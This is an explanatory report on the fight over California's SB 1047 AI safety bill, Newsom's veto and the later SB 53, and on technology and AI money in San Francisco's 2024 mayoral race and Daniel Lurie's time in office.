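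The bill would have required developers to submit their plans to the state attorney general, who could have taken them to court if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The words "directly controlled" mattered to Meta because it gives its Llama models away and can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

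In August Wiener accepted many amendments that Anthropic had proposed. He removed a provision that could have exposed developers to perjury charges for failing to disclose their safety testing fully. He also dropped plans for a new state agency and gave its work to an existing one. Anthropic, which had said it could support an amended bill, then cautiously backed it.

### A quarrel among San Francisco Democrats

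Labour organisations and some technology companies supported the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists mostly trade associations as opponents. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May.

Resistance grew over the summer, much of it in Wiener's own city. According to Local News Matters (2024), the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. In an interview for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Wiener compared the dispute to the gang feud in *West Side Story*.

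Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's congresswoman and a former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill in August, calling it "more harmful than helpful". On 26 August Mayor Breed, usually an ally of Wiener's, wrote a letter opposing it. She was ten weeks from an election in a city that looked to AI companies for its recovery. She agreed with the bill's overall intent but wanted more consultation and no "unnecessary bureaucracy". Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reported that her office could not be reached to explain which bureaucracy she meant. The complaint was odd because Wiener had already agreed to drop the new agency. Wiener replied that the bill "simply requires" companies to evaluate their largest models for catastrophic risk.

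Elon Musk endorsed the bill the same day, calling it "a tough call". He had reason to welcome trouble for OpenAI, his opponent in court, but the bill would also have applied to his own company, xAI, if the company trained a large enough model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early research behind today's AI, supported the bill more warmly. Wiener's office also cited polls in which technology workers favoured it even more than the public did.

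The founders' main worry was the bill's effect on start-ups. Wiener answered that it created no new obligations for start-ups or for businesses that bought AI products. He was right about the bill's text, because very few start-ups can spend $100 million training one model. But his answer didn't cover the risk to the many founders who build their products on models made by OpenAI or Meta, and who stood to lose if those companies released new models more slowly or stopped giving them away.

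Other opponents wanted to leave the matter to Congress. In an open letter that Safe Secure AI (2024) published in May, Wiener wrote that he would be very happy to see a binding federal law, which would probably override his own. He argued that until then, California should not give up its responsibility to protect its residents. This seems right, given how little Congress had done about AI, though companies that operate nationally have a legitimate interest in facing one set of rules.

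Mission Local reported that several members of Congress called the dangers "hypothetical" and some people in the industry called them "science fiction". Wiener pointed out that the large developers had acknowledged the risks and had already voluntarily promised to test for them. He was asking them to keep those promises. This is a strong reply to OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but a weaker one to the founders, who had made no such promises.

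Supporters of the bill suspected other motives. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that took their side, gave the mundane explanation that Pelosi has many friends and donors who invest in technology. It also repeated a rumour that she wanted her daughter to take her seat and saw Wiener as a threat. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said that the investor Ron Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill and seemed to have threatened Wiener's career. Conway is close to Pelosi and Newsom and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. These accounts come from the losing side, and there is little evidence for them.

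The bill passed the Assembly on 28 August. The Senate passed the final version 29–9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The summer's campaign had raised the number of senators voting no from one to nine, far too few to stop the bill, so its opponents needed the governor to veto it.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September, and the Standard published the news at 1:38 that afternoon. Anand (2024), in *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, summarised the bill as requiring companies to prevent their technology "from being used for harm". Wiener's office described the bill in much the same way, unlike the founders who feared for California's technology industry. One summary line is weak evidence about a newspaper, but this one shows no sign of a venture capitalist's newsroom taking his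 industry's side.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor rejected two of the opponents' broadest arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, since training cost is a rough guide to what a model can do and becomes a worse one as training gets cheaper. But it's a strange reason for a veto, which left the large models unregulated as well as the small ones. Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*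 that he would have welcomed such advice while there was still time to change the text.

Newsom also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Those criteria would suit software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the task, but they are a poor test for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A chatbot that can help someone design a biological weapon is dangerous even if its maker sells it for writing emails.

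Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities are developing. Such evidence was scarce in 2024, but the bill would have produced some by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and report incidents. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

None of these reasons explains the veto on its own. Lobbyists on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities had pressed Newsom's office for a month. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that the governor's staff could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have looked safer with so many companies calling the bill dangerous. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume a conspiracy, and it fits the veto message, in which Newsom accepted the bill's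 purpose but criticized its design.

Newsom proposed that a group of researchers work out better rules, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. Her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). At least one of the city's hacker houses, where AI founders live and work together, held an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*).

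### What Wiener won later

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the recommendations of Newsom's working group, and Newsom signed it in 2025. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. It also revives CalCompute. This time, Anthropic backed the bill before Newsom decided whether to sign it.

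Wiener gave up a lot to get the new law, including compulsory annual audits by outsiders and a requirement that companies be able to shut a model down. The law partly addresses Elmore's February 2024 complaint, because outsiders can now compare what a company does with a plan it had to publish. But the company still mostly decides how much safety is enough.

The fight did Wiener no lasting harm in San Francisco. When Pelosi decided to retire, he ran for her seat. In an early count of the June 2026 primary, he led with 41.3% to city supervisor Connie Chan's 28.6% (KTVU, *Live 2026 election results*, 2026). Pelosi endorsed Chan for the November election, but Wiener won, and Chan conceded by the day after the vote (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026).

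Money helped Wiener win. Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. If Conway did threaten to end Wiener's career over SB 1047, he did not succeed, and Wiener takes over Pelosi's seat in January 2027.

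## What part did AI and technology money play in the election of Daniel Lurie?

Technology donors spent heavily on San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, but several of the best known backed candidates who lost. Daniel Lurie paid for about half of his campaign from his family fortune, and he won on the second choices of people who had ranked Mark Farrell first. AI came up mostly as a reason to hope downtown would recover. It became more visible in city politics after the vote, when Lurie put Sam Altman on his transition team.

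### Fourteen rounds of counting

The five leading candidates were all Democrats. London Breed had been mayor since 2018. Farrell, a venture capitalist, had been interim mayor for six months before her. Lurie, an heir to the Levi Strauss jeans fortune, had founded the anti-poverty nonprofit Tipping Point Community and had never worked in government. All three were moderates who wanted more police and fewer tents on the pavements. Aaron Peskin, president of the Board of Supervisors, ran as a progressive, and Ahsha Safaí, another supervisor, relied mainly on small donors.

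San Francisco uses ranked-choice voting. Officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in play. The San Francisco Department of Elections (2024) certified the results on 3 December, with turnout at nearly 79%. The first ten rounds eliminated minor candidates and barely changed the totals.

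| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie | 102,720 (26.3%) | 106,746 (27.7%) | 109,362 (28.5%) | 150,595 (40.8%) | 182,364 (55.0%) |
| Breed | 95,117 (24.4%) | 97,321 (25.2%) | 99,912 (26.0%) | 113,865 (30.9%) | 149,113 (45.0%) |
| Peskin | 89,215 (22.9%) | 92,019 (23.8%) | 96,073 (25.0%) | 104,279 (28.3%) | – |
| Farrell | 72,115 (18.5%) | 76,338 (19.8%) | 78,878 (20.5%) | – | – |
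| Safaí | 11,425 (2.9%) | 13,618 (3.5%) | – | – | – |

Farrell's elimination all but settled the race. Of his 78,878 ballots, 41,233 went to Lurie and 13,953 to Breed, which gave Lurie 27,280 of his final 33,251-vote margin. More than a third of Peskin's ballots then counted for neither finalist, and the rest split almost evenly, with slightly more going to Breed.

Farrell had tried to use the system himself by forming what KQED called an "unlikely alliance" with Safaí, but it helped him little. When Safaí was eliminated, Farrell picked up 2,540 of Safaí's ballots, fewer than any of the other three remaining candidates.

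### AI as an argument about downtown

Breed came closest to making AI part of her case. She declared San Francisco the "AI capital of the world" in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour millions into San Francisco mayor’s race* (2024), and she opposed SB 1047 during the campaign. Farrell proposed tax credits for companies that brought employees back to the office, and incentives for turning offices into homes. Lurie argued that downtown could not recover until its streets were safe and clean.

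These arguments were about economic recovery, and AI companies mattered in them as employers and tenants. In the campaign statements collected in Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in San Francisco, California (2024)*, Breed, Farrell and Lurie focused on crime, drugs, housing and how City Hall was run, and none mentioned AI. Even Keith Freedman, a minor candidate who had written a master's thesis on an AI system, campaigned on homelessness, policing and tourism. The Los Angeles Times (2024) attributed the result to voters fed up with retail theft and tent camps.

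People in the AI business had similar complaints. Camilo Acosta, who ran a $30 million fund for AI startups, gave Lurie $500 and held meet-and-greets for him. He told the Los Angeles Times that thieves had taken laptops from his office and that the police had offered little help.

The power of technology companies was a bigger issue than AI. "My opponents are mostly supported by billionaires," Peskin said at one debate. At another, Safaí told Lurie that his own mother had given his campaign $150. They had reason to expect sympathy from voters, since 75% of respondents to a recent Bay Area survey thought Silicon Valley's top companies had too much power and influence. Yet Peskin got less than a quarter of first-choice votes, so plenty of people evidently distrust technology companies without choosing a mayor on that basis.

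City Hall made two rules about AI in 2024. The Board of Supervisors passed Peskin's ban on software that helps landlords set rents. Such software collects private data from competing landlords and recommends what each should charge, so it can raise rents much as a cartel would, without the landlords meeting. The second rule makes city departments disclose the AI they use. Both rules deal with how people use AI, whereas SB 1047 was meant to restrict the companies that build the most powerful models.

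### Who paid for the campaigns

San Francisco limits a donor to $500 per candidate, but there is no limit on gifts to independent committees or ballot-measure campaigns, or on how much of their own money candidates put into their campaigns. The city offers public money to candidates who accept a spending ceiling, which started at $1.7 million for mayoral candidates. The San Francisco Ethics Commission (2025) explains that it can raise a candidate's ceiling when rivals' money exceeds it. But a higher ceiling doesn't supply the money to spend, and a challenger could get at most $1.2 million in public funds.

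Lurie personally spent more than seven times that amount. Mission Local (2024) reported that he spent over $8.6 million of his own money and that an outside committee supporting him spent another $6.6 million, including $1 million from his mother, Miriam Haas. According to Mission Local, spending on his behalf came to $156.14 for each first-choice vote, compared with $85.03 for Farrell, $58.86 for Breed and $34.27 for Peskin. Those rates imply that Lurie's side spent more than Breed's and Farrell's combined.

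The large technology donors were divided. The amounts below come from campaign filings, as reported by Mission Local, the Los Angeles Times and KQED's *Who's Pouring Millions Into San Francisco's Expensive Mayor's Race?* (2024).

| Donor | Business | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Moritz | Venture capital | Nearly $2.6 million | TogetherSF's committee for Proposition D |
| Michael Moritz | Venture capital | $600,000 | Farrell's committee for Proposition D |
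| Chris Larsen | Ripple (cryptocurrency) | $850,000 | Support for Breed |
| Jan Koum | WhatsApp | $500,000 | Committee for Lurie |
| Tony Xu | DoorDash | $100,000 | Committee for Breed |
| Ron Conway | Start-up investment | $100,000 | Committee against Peskin |

None of these people made their fortune in AI, though Conway had invested in it. Donors outside technology also spent large sums. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $1.2 million to a committee for Breed. Thomas Coates, a property investor, and William Oberndorf, a billionaire who had given to Republicans, together gave $950,000 to support Farrell. A union, SEIU Local 1021, spent $476,000 against him.

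Lurie also had technology money. In April, SFist (2024) reported that he had raised about four times as much as Breed, mostly from technology founders, venture capitalists and his mother. But because he had his own fortune, he depended on technology donors less than his rivals did.

It is harder to say how many votes the money won. Sextant Strategies, a polling firm, had Lurie at 17% in early August and 27% in mid-October, and advertising may have helped by making him better known. But Peskin rose from 12% to 21% over the same period with far less money. Some of both gains must have come from the 18% who were undecided in August. Lurie probably could not have won without heavy spending, since he began with no record in office. But spending alone did not guarantee a win, and Proposition D failed despite Moritz's money.

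### Moritz's candidate and Moritz's newspaper

TogetherSF's charter measure, Proposition D, would have halved the number of city commissions and given the mayor more power. Moritz told Mission Local that the measure would matter more in the long run than who became mayor, and he spent $3.2 million on it.

Moritz's $600,000 for Farrell's side went to a Proposition D committee that Farrell controlled. According to the San Francisco Ethics Commission (2024), Farrell launched his mayoral committee on 5 February and formed the Proposition D committee on 18 March. The Proposition D committee could accept donations of any size, and its advertising promoted Farrell along with the measure. Breed called it a "slush fund". Moritz said that its creation had caught him "completely by surprise". That may be true, but he gave it $500,000 in September and another $100,000 in late October, by which time he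 knew how Farrell was using it.

Days before the election, Farrell agreed to pay the largest ethics fine in the city's history, over funds shared between the two committees. He called on the Ethics Commission to write better guidelines, KQED reported. An audit later found that his mayoral campaign had complied with the law, according to SFist (2026). Farrell finished fourth, and Proposition D lost by 13 points.

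The Standard's reporters were covering a race in which their owner, Moritz, was funding one candidate and attacking another in print. Breed pulled out of a debate that TogetherSF was due to host in May, accusing the group of favouring Farrell. On 16 October Moritz published an opinion piece in the *New York Times* that blamed Peskin for much of the city's decline.

Mission Local noted that the Standard did not defer to Farrell, and Carr's complaints were about technology founders, not the mayoral candidates. The headlines look like ordinary campaign reporting. Josh Koehn's account of Breed's campaign launch in May was headlined "Mayor Breed kicks off reelection campaign, drop-kicks foes", which makes her sound formidable. In April Han Li wrote about Ellen Lee Zhou, a social worker on the far right, under a headline that said she "could decide the race". Zhou did not decide it. She had 10,094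 votes when she was eliminated, less than a third of Lurie's final margin, and Lurie and Farrell gained almost the same number of them.

The Standard still had a conflict of interest, even if this did not distort its news coverage. Moritz's ownership was public knowledge, but someone reading a single article about Proposition D would not learn that the owner had put $3.2 million behind the measure unless the article said so. Moritz planned to start charging for the Standard after the election, but he said he would keep funding both the newspaper and TogetherSF for at least five or six years.

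### Altman joins the transition

On 18 November Lurie announced three advisers and seven co-chairs for his transition. Altman was a co-chair, as were a former fire chief, a retired police commander, the chair of the local Democratic Party and Ned Segal, Twitter's former finance chief. The team was to help Lurie choose his staff, get to know more than 50 city agencies and plan his first 100 days. He would inherit a budget deficit of nearly $800 million, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor-Elect Daniel Lurie Taps OpenAI Founder for Transition Team* (2024).

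Lurie did not specify what each co-chair would do. He did say in an interview that he would work with Altman to bring AI into city government, Mission Local reported.

SFist (2024) asked what qualified Altman to help run a city and whether he wanted to steer contracts to OpenAI. It also suggested that Lurie was making peace with venture capitalists who had preferred Farrell, such as Garry Tan, who held Altman's old job as head of Y Combinator. Tim Redmond, a veteran left-wing reporter, was more relaxed in 48 Hills' *Lurie’s transition team*. He noted that Moritz, Conway, Larsen and Tan were not on the team. He thought most of the appointments were honorary, and that Lurie's real direction would become clear when he hired his senior staff.

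Redmond's reading fits the known facts better. Altman had an undefined role on a large team that had 51 days to work before Lurie took office on 8 January 2025, and SFist offered no evidence for its suspicion about contracts. But the appointment was a conflict of interest, whether or not Altman took advantage of it, because it gave the head of a company that sells AI a chance to advise the incoming mayor on how the city should use it.

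### Lurie and AI companies in office

Lurie had promised to bring AI into city government, and in July 2025 the city did so by giving about 30,000 employees access to Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. His administration also let Waymo into the airport.

The donors who had opposed Lurie later backed him. Mission Local (2026) reported in April that Moritz had pledged $2 million to Lurie's own plan to strengthen the mayor's powers, and that Larsen and his wife had contributed another $2 million. Larsen now thought the mayor was "doing a great job". Eric Jaye, a political consultant, was not surprised, because he saw only slight ideological differences between Lurie and Breed. On this view, the donors were supporting much the same programme as before, under a different mayor.

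Lurie did not side with Moritz and Larsen on everything. He opposed a business-backed measure on the June 2026 ballot to which they gave a combined $1.3 million. The Chamber of Commerce had created the measure to counter a union-backed tax aimed at highly paid chief executives, which Lurie also opposed.

By then the AI company Anthropic was also among the large donors. It gave $500,000 to Lurie's campaign for a property tax, planned for the November 2026 ballot, to rescue Muni, the city's bus and rail service. Ripple and Airbnb gave the same amount. The unions that supported the tax had given $55,000 in total.
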